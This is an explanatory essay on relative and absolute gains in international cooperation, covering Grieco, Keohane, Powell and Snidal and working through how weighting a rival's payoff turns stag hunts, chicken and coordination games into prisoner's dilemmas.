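# Relative Gains and International Cooperation: Theory, Evidence and Rivalry over AI

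## What are relative gains, and which games are used to study them?

In international relations, a state's relative gain is what it gets from an agreement minus what its partner gets. Its absolute gain is what it gets compared with having no agreement. If a tariff cut would raise state A's yearly income by 2 billion dollars and state B's by 5 billion, those amounts are their absolute gains. A's relative gain is 2 − 5 = −3 billion dollars, and B's is +3 billion.

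If states care about absolute gains, both should sign, since the deal makes each better off. If they care about relative gains, A may refuse, because B would gain 3 billion a year more than A and, if B is a rival, might one day spend the money on warships. If A subtracted even half of B's gain from its own, it would value the deal at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 billion a year. Two states can both make absolute gains from a deal, but their relative gains always add up to zero, so two states that cared only about the gap could never find a deal that pleased both. Few scholars think that states are quite like that. They disagree about how much states care about the gap, with which partners and in what circumstances.

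### Anarchy and the two schools

The usual explanation of why a state would mind its partner's gain starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states could make them keep their agreements. The term does not imply disorder. Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) argues that states cannot guarantee their promises because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher body, and that the fear of a broken promise can prevent a deal that would have left everyone better off. Yet Oye also points out that anarchy has produced both arms races and arms control, and both trade wars and tariff truces. Since anarchy is constant but the results vary, something else has to explain why one deal succeeds and another fails.

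Neorealists hold that anarchy makes states watch their position relative to other states. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz founded the school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumed that states are the main actors in an anarchic system and that their first aim is to survive. He deduced that they will care a great deal about the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau saw power as an end in itself. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz treated it as a means, and argued that a state can run risks by having too much of it as well as too little. An insecure state offered a profitable deal therefore has to ask "who will gain more?" as well as whether both sides will gain. Its partner could later spend the extra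 wealth on an army, and no world government would stop that army.

Neoliberal institutionalists accept that states are self-interested and that no one governs them, but are more hopeful about cooperation. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that economic cooperation can continue without a single dominant state, or hegemon, to uphold it. In Keohane's account, international regimes, which are agreed rules and procedures for a field such as trade, help by giving governments information about each other and making agreements easier to reach and promises easier to believe. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who studied cooperation with game theory and computer tournaments, supplied the other main argument, that states have a selfish reason to cooperate now if they expect to deal with each other again. Joseph Grieco opened the relative-gains debate in 1988 by replying that this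 reasoning leaves out the partner's gain.

In a teaching note, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), the political scientist Steven Miller objects that courses often present the two schools as rival findings about whether states pursue relative or absolute gains. Drawing on Robert Powell's work, Miller argues that the two camps put different preferences into the same simple model and then argue about the results, a dispute that observing behaviour cannot settle. On this view, how much a state minds its partner's gain should be explained by how dangerous its surroundings are, rather than assumed from the start. This is a fair objection to the textbook version, and the model is worth learning properly because both camps rely on it.

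### Two-by-two games

The model is a game between two players, each with two choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values one of the four possible outcomes. In most of the games below, the choices are to cooperate (for example, keep to an arms limit or lower a tariff) or to defect (build the weapons or keep the tariff). Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. R is the reward each player receives when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each receives when both defect. When only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. In every table, player A's payoff comes first.

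| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **A defects** | T, S | P, P |

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either player.

**Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S).** Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, first tried this game on a pair of colleagues in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the accompanying story came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by confessing, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed.

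| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose states A and B must each choose whether to honour a limit on missiles. If B honours it, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by honouring the limit and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating in either case, and so does B. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium, and it leaves them with 1 each when they could have had 3.

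The **stag hunt** (R > T > P > S) takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one can leave to chase a hare. Swapping the values of R and T in the prisoner's dilemma gives this game.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, neither hunter gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, since 4 is more than 3. Both cooperating is an equilibrium, but so is both defecting, because a hunter who waits alone for the stag eats nothing. Each hunter's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. With these numbers, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. If the hare were worth 3 whatever the other hunter did, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, A would need to be more than 75 percent sure. Many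 people who study arms control would rather see states in this game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Oye, following Robert Jervis, noted that states can sometimes move from the dilemma to this game by raising the value of mutual restraint relative to the gain from exploiting the other side.

**Chicken (T > R > S > P).** Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both crash. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so S now ranks above P.

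| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A wants to stand firm if B will yield, and to yield if B will stand firm. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one side yields and the other gets the payoff of 4. A military crisis has this structure when both governments dread war and each hopes the other dreads it more.

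In the **battle of the sexes**, both players want to agree but prefer different agreements. In the textbook example, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. For states, a common example is choosing a shared technical standard, X or Y, when A's firms already use X and B's already use Y. The payoff labels T, R, P and S do not apply here, because neither choice is a betrayal.

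| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Once the two have settled on a standard, neither wants to leave it, so there is no cheating to police. But they may fail to settle on one, because each prefers a different equilibrium. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this problem with two friends and two pubs. A wants X even if it is indifferent to what B receives, because X gives it 4 instead of 2. A quarrel over who gets the better half of a bargain is therefore not, on its own, evidence that anyone cares about relative gains.

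Early theorists of cooperation thought coordination problems were fairly easy. James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998), reports that they gave the choice of telecommunications standards as an example and regarded the prisoner's dilemma as both harder and more typical of world politics. Duncan Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), had already warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, since coordination games have quite different properties.

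**Deadlock (T > P > R > S).** Deadlock is the prisoner's dilemma with the order of R and P reversed, so both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, both states defect and neither regrets it. Oye's example is an arms race that Washington and Moscow both prefer to arms control. One unwilling side is enough to prevent a deal, because both must agree to it. A deadlock can look like a prisoner's dilemma because both end without an agreement, but the remedies differ. Inspections and penalties may help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants the treaty but fears cheating, but they don't help in a deadlock, where neither side wants the treaty in its present form. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an analyst who sees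 conflict should check for deadlock before asking why states failed to realise a common interest. This matters for relative gains because a deal that looks financially profitable to both sides may be a deadlock once a government counts what its rival would get.

### Repetition and the shadow of the future

Two states that play the prisoner's dilemma once will defect. But states usually deal with each other repeatedly, and the institutionalists based much of their case on that fact. If A cheats today, B can refuse to cooperate tomorrow, so A has to weigh the extra 1 it gains now against what it loses later.

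Even if cooperation adds up to more over time, two states will defect if they both know which round is the last. Suppose they know that they will meet exactly ten times. Both defect in the tenth round because there are no later rounds to consider. Nothing A does in the ninth round can change that, so both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The argument fails if neither state knows which round is the last. Oye thought governments were normally in this position, and Axelrod (2000) likewise made cooperation depend on players not knowing when the game will end.

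The shadow of the future is the weight that later rounds carry in today's choice. Theorists write it as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. It can stand for the chance that there will be another round, or for how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's, and the mathematics is the same. Suppose that A and B each cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, cooperating throughout is worth

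3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting now brings 4 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. In general the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round, but their size also matters when the game is repeated. For example, if the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 5, sustaining cooperation requires players to value the next round's payoffs at least half as much as the current round's.

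A government can use a more forgiving strategy than permanent punishment, such as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, and the entrants in the second had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has since declined somewhat, and it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely followed Axelrod's rules. Cooperation is not guaranteed however much the players value the future, because it is also an equilibrium for both to always defect.

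Laboratory experiments show that people can fail to cooperate even where the theory allows it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most played repeated games in which a random draw decided after each round whether there would be another. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game that matches the one in the table above except for its scale. The chance of another round made little difference to participants new to the experiment. An estimated 49 percent of them would cooperate when that chance was about one in ten, and 62 percent when it was about nine in ten. By their fifteenth repeated game, the estimates were 20 and 81 percent. Even with that experience, only about half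 would cooperate when the chance was one in two, well above the threshold of 1/3. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, so these percentages do not carry over to governments.

In world politics, cooperation through repeated play depends on further conditions. A state must be able to detect cheating by its partner, which is hard when export subsidies are hidden or weapons are secret, and to respond in kind even when its own arms makers or protected industries resist. Institutions can help detect cheating. In chicken, repetition may even hinder cooperation, because a driver who expects to race again has a reason to build a reputation for never swerving.

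The most demanding condition, in Oye's account, is that one round must not greatly change the payoffs of the next. Yearly military budgets come fairly close to meeting this condition, but a surprise attack that cripples the other side fails to meet it. Miller goes further and argues that a game in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The calculation above assumed that A could always respond to B's cheating by defecting in return. If B's 5 billion a year eventually buys the means to overpower A, A can no longer retaliate, so it has a reason to consider B's gains before it signs.

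## Why might a state refuse a deal that makes it better off?

State A might turn down the tariff deal because it expected B to cheat. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, pointed out that A might refuse even if it were certain that B would keep its word, because B would still collect its 5 billion dollars a year.

### Grieco's argument

Grieco made the case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), which criticized the institutionalists Axelrod, Keohane, Charles Lipson and Arthur Stein. Keohane had set out to show that realism's own assumptions did not imply its pessimism about cooperation. Grieco replied that the institutionalists used the word "anarchy" but left out half of what realists meant by it.

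To the institutionalists, anarchy meant that nobody enforces promises. Lipson wrote that states lack the reliable guarantees that governments give to contracts at home, so that "constraints on opportunism are weak". The institutionalists therefore saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and their remedies were those that suit a repeated prisoner's dilemma, such as monitoring, reciprocity and an expectation of continued dealings. Their account assumes that each state looks only at its own payoff, an assumption that Stein stated openly and called liberal.

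Realists add that under anarchy nobody prevents states from attacking each other. The French writer Raymond Aron described international relations as taking place "within the shadow of war". The attacker could be a state that is not an enemy now. Waltz thought that two governments might fail to cooperate even if neither had a hostile character or plans, because neither could be sure what the other would want later. In his example, two states split a joint gain two to one, and the state with the larger share might one day use it against the other.

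Grieco concluded that states consider both the size of their own gains and how those gains compare with their partners'. He wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even if that means giving up large absolute gains. The Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout quotes the passage in full in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992).

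Inspections don't help with this problem, because the more faithfully B carries out the agreement, the more certain the gap becomes. But the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. It shows only that A has a reason to give B's gain some weight if B might become an enemy and might turn tariff revenue into weapons. How much weight depends on how likely those two things are, which can't be determined from anarchy alone.

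### Fear of falling behind and the wish to get ahead

Grieco calls states that reason this way "defensive positionalists". Their basic aim in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Oran Young had instead taken realists to mean that states seek the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa had suggested that a state might show "negative altruism", valuing a larger lead over another state as well as a larger payoff for itself. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco accepts that some states are like this, but holds that all states fear that others will gain on them.

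Suppose A can choose between a deal in which both sides gain 3 and one in which A gains 2.5 and B gains 1. A defensive positionalist takes the first, because it gains more that way and B doesn't move ahead. A state that wants a lead may take the second. Two states that fear falling behind can both accept an equal split, so they can cooperate more easily than two states that each insist on a lead, which only one can have.

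John Mearsheimer's theory, offensive realism, is about states that want the lead. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out the five assumptions on which Mearsheimer built it in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001):

- No authority stands above states.
- Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
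- Survival is a great power's first goal.
- Great powers choose their strategies rationally.

Mearsheimer concludes that the safest course is to become the most powerful state in the system. Since oceans make it very hard to dominate the whole world, a great power should try to dominate its own region and keep any other state from dominating another region. Like Grieco's states, such a state acts out of fear for its survival, but a balance of power doesn't satisfy it because a rival with aggressive plans might upset the balance.

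Critics whom Slenzok cites object that these assumptions hardly differ from Waltz's, although Waltz reached the opposite conclusion about how much power a state should want. The reasoning also has a gap, because a state might be safer as a hegemon and still be foolish to try to become one. Four of the five attempts that Mearsheimer discusses failed, and most ended in disaster for the state that tried: Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere, where its competitors were unusually weak. Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* explains that defensive realists believe most states are fairly secure most of the time, so expansion is often futile or self-defeating. A government can therefore worry about a partner's gains without wanting primacy,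 and Grieco's argument does not depend on Mearsheimer's.

### The coefficient k

Grieco also put the idea into a formula. Let V be a state's own payoff and W its partner's. The state's utility, meaning the value it places on the outcome, is

U = V − k(W − V).

The term in brackets is the partner's lead, and k, the "coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs", measures how much the state minds that lead. Grieco compared k to the defence coefficient in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races. That coefficient measures how strongly a state feels it must match a rival's new weapons.

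Grieco expected k to vary between relationships. It should be higher with an old adversary than with an old ally, higher when the issue bears on security than when only prosperity is involved, and higher for a state whose power is declining than for one whose power is rising. Grieco also cited what Karl Deutsch called a security community, a group of states with real assurance that they will not fight one another, such as Canada and the United States or Norway and Sweden. k should be very low there, but Grieco insisted that it stays above zero even between allies, because nobody can rule out a change in their relationship. A second 1988 article, *Realist Theory and the Problem of International Cooperation*, put the coefficient into an amended prisoner's dilemma and explored these influences further.

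Many later writers prefer a weight, r, that runs from 0 to 1, with U = V − rW. The two versions describe the same preferences. Multiplying out Grieco's formula gives

U = (1 + k)V − kW = (1 + k) × [V − (k / (1 + k))W].

The factor (1 + k) is positive and the same for every deal, so removing it doesn't change which deal a state prefers. This leaves V − rW, where r = k / (1 + k). If payoffs are measured relative to no deal, a state signs when V is greater than rW, that is, when its own gain is more than a fraction r of its partner's.

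| k | r | Most the partner can gain for each 1 the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| extremely large | close to 1 | barely more than 1 |

In the tariff deal, A gains 2 billion and B gains 5 billion, so A's gain is 0.4 times B's. A signs if r is below 0.4, which is the same as k being below two-thirds. A state with a k of exactly 1 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing the smaller share of Waltz's two-to-one split.

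Lieshout noticed that a state following Grieco's formula would refuse fewer deals than his prose implies. Suppose a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. According to the prose, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But with a k of 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. If the partner gained only 26, k would have to exceed 25 before the state refused. Lieshout considered this a defect, since Grieco had introduced k to show why cooperation is difficult. But it can equally count in the formula's favour, because states do accept smaller shares, whereas the prose, taken literally, describes a state with an r of 1, which never would.

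Lieshout also complained that Grieco compared a state's gain with its partner's but not with what would happen without a deal. A state that a third power is about to destroy will join an alliance even if its ally profits far more. Measuring payoffs from the no-deal outcome partly answers this complaint, because rescue then counts as an enormous gain. But if the ally's gain were large enough, the formula would still predict that the state refuses the alliance and is destroyed.

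The formula also fits defensive positionality rather badly. When a state is ahead, the bracket is negative, so subtracting it adds to the state's utility. In the earlier choice between 3 each and a split of 2.5 to 1, if k is 1, A's utility is 3 from the equal deal and 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 from the unequal one. A therefore acts as Gowa's negative altruist, giving up half a unit of its own gain to hold B back. Grieco did intend a lead to add something to a state's utility, but he said that the fear of a partner's lead mattered more, and the formula gives the two equal weight. A state that only feared falling behind would subtract k times its partner's lead when there was one and otherwise count just its own payoff, so it would choose the equal deal. The weight r has the same flaw, which makes states look more hostile to each other's gains than Grieco described them.

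### The institutionalist reply

Before 1988, institutionalists thought relative gains were a problem in only a few areas. Keohane thought they might block cooperation over "positional goods" such as status, which one state can have only if others don't. Lipson expected states to care about who gained more in security relations but not in economic ones. Grieco made a broader claim and proposed to test it where it was least likely to hold, in economic relations among the rich Western states. He was then completing a study of one such case, the trade codes of the Tokyo Round.

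After Grieco's criticism, Keohane argued that states' concern for relative gains depends on conditions that a theory has to identify. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) wrote that scholars should find out when relative gains matter, and that they would waste the debate if they kept asking whether they do. The conditions may include the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence.

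Keohane and Lisa Martin were answering an article in which Mearsheimer argued that states think mainly about the gap in gains before they agree to cooperate. They pointed out that he admitted later in the article that this might not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when states have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Mearsheimer had also written that every state would like to be the most formidable military power. Keohane and Martin replied that nobody believes this of Switzerland or Argentina, and that the United States could reasonably have expected to reach that position between the world wars but did not seek it. They objected to a theory that starts with a universal claim and adds exceptions after the facts are known.

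The objection weakens Grieco's argument much less than Mearsheimer's, because Grieco tied k to circumstances from the start and said in advance which ones should raise it. He and Keohane disagreed about the level of k among friendly states in ordinary times. If it is close to zero, institutionalists can ignore it when they study trade between allies. But at 0.5, an ally would refuse any deal that gave its partner more than three times its own gain.

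Keohane and Martin added that institutions are more useful to a state that worries about the gap, because they can report how much each side gains, for example by disclosing how much each member of an alliance spends on arms. This is true if governments tend to overestimate the gap. But if A had expected the gains to be about equal, an accurate report that A would gain 2 and B would gain 5 would give A its first reason to refuse the deal.

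### Can a preference explain a refusal?

Robert Powell had a more basic objection. Suppose A turns down the tariff deal. If an analyst infers from the refusal that A has a high k, then using that high k to explain the refusal adds nothing to what the analyst saw, and no refusal could count against the explanation. The same objection applied to the institutionalists whenever they inferred from a signed agreement that a state cared about absolute gains.

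Economists assume that all firms want profit, so they attribute a monopolist's higher prices to its lack of competitors rather than to greater greed. Powell wanted to study states in the same way, as Miller recounts in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) uses a simple game to link a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces, including the use of force, and treats many of the differences between the two schools as special cases.

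Suppose that A cares only about its own income, but that B's lead of 3 billion dollars creates a 10 percent chance that B will later attack and cost A 30 billion. The deal brings A 2 billion and an expected loss of 3 billion, so it is worth −1 billion. Grieco's formula with a k of 1 gives the same figure, 2 − 3 = −1, for a state that dislikes B's lead in itself. An observer who saw only the refusal couldn't tell which account was correct. But if a change in military technology made an attack by B impossible, the first state would sign, while the second, with its k unchanged, would still refuse. The first account suggests better defences as a remedy, and the second suggests a more equal split.

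Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, traced part of the confusion about states' preferences to the prisoner's dilemma. Scholars should distinguish what a state ultimately wants (its preference over outcomes) from what it chooses to do in its situation (its preference over actions). In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the distinction makes no practical difference, because a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In most other games, a state's best action depends on what it expects others to do, and a state that wants only security or wealth may act as though it wanted to limit its partner's gains.

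Powell allowed that Grieco's formula could serve as a "reduced form", a summary that stands in for a longer chain of causes. In this reading, k is shorthand for the danger that A would face if B pulled ahead. Grieco's list of influences supports this reading, because an analyst can observe past enmity and declining power before a negotiation begins. Using them to predict k would avoid the circular reasoning. However, Powell doubted that Grieco meant the formula this way, since Grieco appeared to say that any correct account of a state's utility must contain a term for relative gains. Powell replied that this may be true in one model and false in another.

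James Fearon later made an argument similar to Powell's in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In one part of the article, states arm to deter attack because they don't know whether others want their territory. The cost of arming makes the status quo worth less to them, which gives their neighbours more reason to fear them.

### The exchange of 1993

Grieco answered both of his formal critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), an exchange in the *American Political Science Review*. According to the abstract, he rejected Duncan Snidal's model, in which relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because he thought its assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof, meant to show that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

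Grieco was kinder to Powell's model, which he called constructive, but he said it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. His 1988 articles suggest that these might include a declining economy or a long memory of invasion, either of which may lead a government to resist an unequal deal even if its partner could not profitably attack it at present. Powell could reply that such a government is worrying about future constraints, and that a model with a longer horizon would capture them. Powell and Snidal each described their work as drawing on both realism and neoliberalism, and neither denied that a partner's gain can be a danger.

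By then all three accepted that the concern varies with circumstances. They still disagreed about whether it is one of a state's basic aims or a result of its situation, and about how much of it remains between friends. Both questions bear on the case of a government that turns down a profitable but unequal deal with a partner it has no reason to fear, now or later. Grieco's claim that k never reaches zero allows for such a refusal, whereas an approach like Powell's would need another explanation. Clear examples are hard to find, because a government that refuses an unequal deal may only be holding out for a bigger share.

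## How does weighing a rival's payoff change a cooperation game?

Grieco and Powell disagreed about why a state minds its partner's gain, but either way, the effect on a game can be calculated by replacing every payoff with V − rW and checking which game results. Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and r is the weight the state gives to its partner's payoff. Except where an author is named, the thresholds and discount factors below are new derivations from this formula, not published results.

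### The new payoffs

Suppose that both states have the same r. If both cooperate, each receives R and subtracts r times the R that its partner receives, which leaves (1 − r)R. A state that defects on a cooperator receives T and subtracts r times S. The whole table becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | (1 − r)R, (1 − r)R | S − rT, T − rS |
| **A defects** | T − rS, S − rT | (1 − r)P, (1 − r)P |

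R and P shrink because equal gains partly cancel out. To see what A will do, compare its two choices against each move by B. If B cooperates, defecting improves A's position by

(T − R) + r(R − S).

If B defects, defecting improves A's position by

(P − S) + r(T − P).

The first bracket in each line is A's incentive before it cared about B. The second is the harm that A's defection does to B. Defection by A cuts B's payoff from R to S if B cooperates, and from T to P if B defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, defection always hurts the partner, so any r above zero makes defection more attractive whatever the partner does.

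The size of the payoffs now matters even in a single round, where previously only their order mattered. The two states' payoffs must also be in the same unit, since A is subtracting one from the other. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, note that a game about relative payoffs assumes payoffs can be compared between players, an assumption game theory normally does without. This is easy to accept for tariff revenue in dollars, but harder when one side gains export income and the other gains access to a technology.

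### How a stag hunt or a game of chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma

Take a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. With r at one half, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each hunter now does better by leaving, whatever the other does, though both would still prefer the stag. A hunter who leaves a companion at the post gives up 1, the difference between 4 and 3, but costs the companion 3, the difference between 4 and 1. Leaving becomes worthwhile once r times 3 is more than 1. In general, a stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when r is above

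(R − T) / (R − S),

which here is 1/3.

Cooperation becomes harder well before r reaches the threshold. With these payoffs, a hunter who is indifferent to the other's payoff should stay if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to stay. For a hunter with an r of 0.2, the required likelihood rises to 75 percent. It reaches 100 percent at an r of 1/3, and above that the hunter should leave even if it is certain the other will stay. A government with a modest concern for relative gains may therefore pull out of an arms agreement over a doubt it would otherwise have tolerated.

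One such state is enough to prevent cooperation. If A's r is one half and B's is zero, A will defect whatever B does. B knows this and defects too, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. An observer might conclude from B's behaviour that B also cared about relative gains, when B was only protecting itself against A.

In chicken, the concern works on a different part of the game. Let T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get from a crash, but it also lets the other driver have 4 instead of 1. Swerving therefore gains the driver 1 and gives the rival 3. Once r is above

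(S − P) / (T − P),

which is again 1/3, a driver would rather crash than let the other win. Both drivers now go straight whatever they expect the other to do, and chicken has become a prisoner's dilemma.

If only one driver minds the other's payoff that much, that driver wins. Suppose that A's r is one half, B's is zero, and B knows this. A will go straight, so B's best choice is to swerve, which leaves A with 4 and B with 2. In a stag hunt, the same values of r left both states worse off than if they had cooperated. A government in a crisis therefore has a reason to make its rival believe that it cares strongly about relative gains, even if it doesn't. But both governments may do this, and then neither backs down.

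Stag hunts and games of chicken are special cases of a more general result. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, place all symmetric two-by-two games on one plane, apart from those in which R equals P. They rescale each game so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection is worth 0. Two numbers then describe the game: the rescaled sucker's payoff, s, and the rescaled temptation payoff, t. A game in which both states prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection is a prisoner's dilemma when t is above 1 and s is below 0. Applying the weight r changes the two numbers to

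s′ = (s − rt) / (1 − r) and t′ = (t − rs) / (1 − r).

These add up to s + t whatever r is, but the gap between t and s grows by a factor of (1 + r) / (1 − r), which is 3 when r is one half. In the stag hunt above, that moves s from −0.5 to −1.5 and t from 0.5 to 1.5. The gap grows without limit as r approaches 1, so every symmetric game in which R is greater than P and T is greater than S becomes a prisoner's dilemma at some r below 1.

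Mengesha and colleagues used the plane to study how a population settles on one kind of game. They varied people's attitudes to risk and loss and did not use a weight on the other player's payoff. In their model, populations with identical material payoffs ended up in different games, some in a cooperative coordination game and others in a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how people valued those payoffs. This result comes from a mathematical model, but like the calculation with r, it shows that an analyst who knows only the material payoffs may not know which game the players think they are in.

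A strong enough concern about relative gains can create conflict in a game that otherwise has none. In one example from Duersch and colleagues, R = 4, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0. Each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both. If r is above 1/2, the game becomes a stag hunt, because a player would rather defect against a defector than fall behind. If r is above 2/3, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Heckathorn (1996), writing about collective action, reports that games of this type are sometimes called "spite", because they contain no conflict unless the players are competitive enough to try to minimise each other's payoffs. In this example, players can defect without being that hostile, since a player with an r of 0.7 defects but still values its own payoff more than its partner's loss.

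### Why outright refusal needs unequal gains

None of these changes produces a deadlock. If R is greater than P, then (1 − r)R is greater than (1 − r)P for every r below 1, so two states offered equal gains still prefer a kept agreement to no agreement. They may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement, but neither has a reason to reject its terms.

A state may reject a deal if the gains are unequal. If a is its own gain, b is its partner's, and r is the weight it puts on its partner's gain, it refuses when r is greater than a/b. In the tariff deal, this threshold was 0.4 for state A.

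The difference matters for what a negotiator should do. Suppose the tariff deal is a prisoner's dilemma when r is zero, with these payoffs in billions:

| | B lowers its tariff | B keeps its tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A lowers its tariff** | 2, 5 | −1, 6 |
| **A keeps its tariff** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If r, the weight on the rival's payoff, is one half for both, A values mutual tariff cuts at 2 − (0.5 × 5) = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both keep their tariffs. B values the cuts at 5 − (0.5 × 2) = 4. A is in a deadlock while B is still in a prisoner's dilemma, so B might offer stricter inspections that would not persuade A to cut its tariffs.

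When two states have the same r, each will accept a deal only if its share of the total gain is more than r / (1 + r). If r is one half, each must receive over a third, so any split between one third and two thirds suits both. If r is 0.8, each must receive over 44 percent, so only nearly equal splits are acceptable. Some acceptable split exists as long as r is below 1 and the gain can be divided freely. But many real agreements come as a package, and the available packages may all fall outside the acceptable range.

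### When two states want different agreements

The battle of the sexes has this problem. Let a state receive 2 if both adopt its preferred standard, 1 if both adopt its partner's, and 0 if they fail to agree. A prefers X and B prefers Y. With the weight r, the payoffs become:

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 2 − r, 1 − 2r | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 1 − 2r, 2 − r |

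If r is below 1/2, the game works as before, and each state would rather accept the other's standard than have none in common. Above 1/2, the payoff from accepting the other's standard, 1 − 2r, is negative, so each state prefers incompatible standards. A now insists on X whatever B does, and B insists on Y. Both get 0, and no single standard suits both. The example in the first section, with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, has the same threshold, because only the ratio of the two gains matters.

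The states can still benefit by taking turns. Over two rounds, one on each standard, a state receives (2 − r) + (1 − 2r) = 3(1 − r), which is positive for any r below 1. Countries can rotate the chair of an organisation or the host city of a conference, though they cannot easily switch telephone networks every year. They can also settle two standards at once, with each side choosing one.

Taking turns creates a temptation that the original game didn't have. When it is B's turn, A does better in that round by refusing, since 0 is more than 1 − 2r. A goes along only if it cares enough about its own turn in the next round. If a refusal ends the arrangement for good, A needs a discount factor of at least

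(2r − 1) / (2 − r).

With an r of 0.75, for example, this is 0.4. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal compared the two games on several dimensions, including the number of times the players meet. In an ordinary battle of the sexes, an agreement holds without any threat of future punishment. Once r is above 1/2, the only arrangement both sides will accept depends on such a threat, as cooperation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

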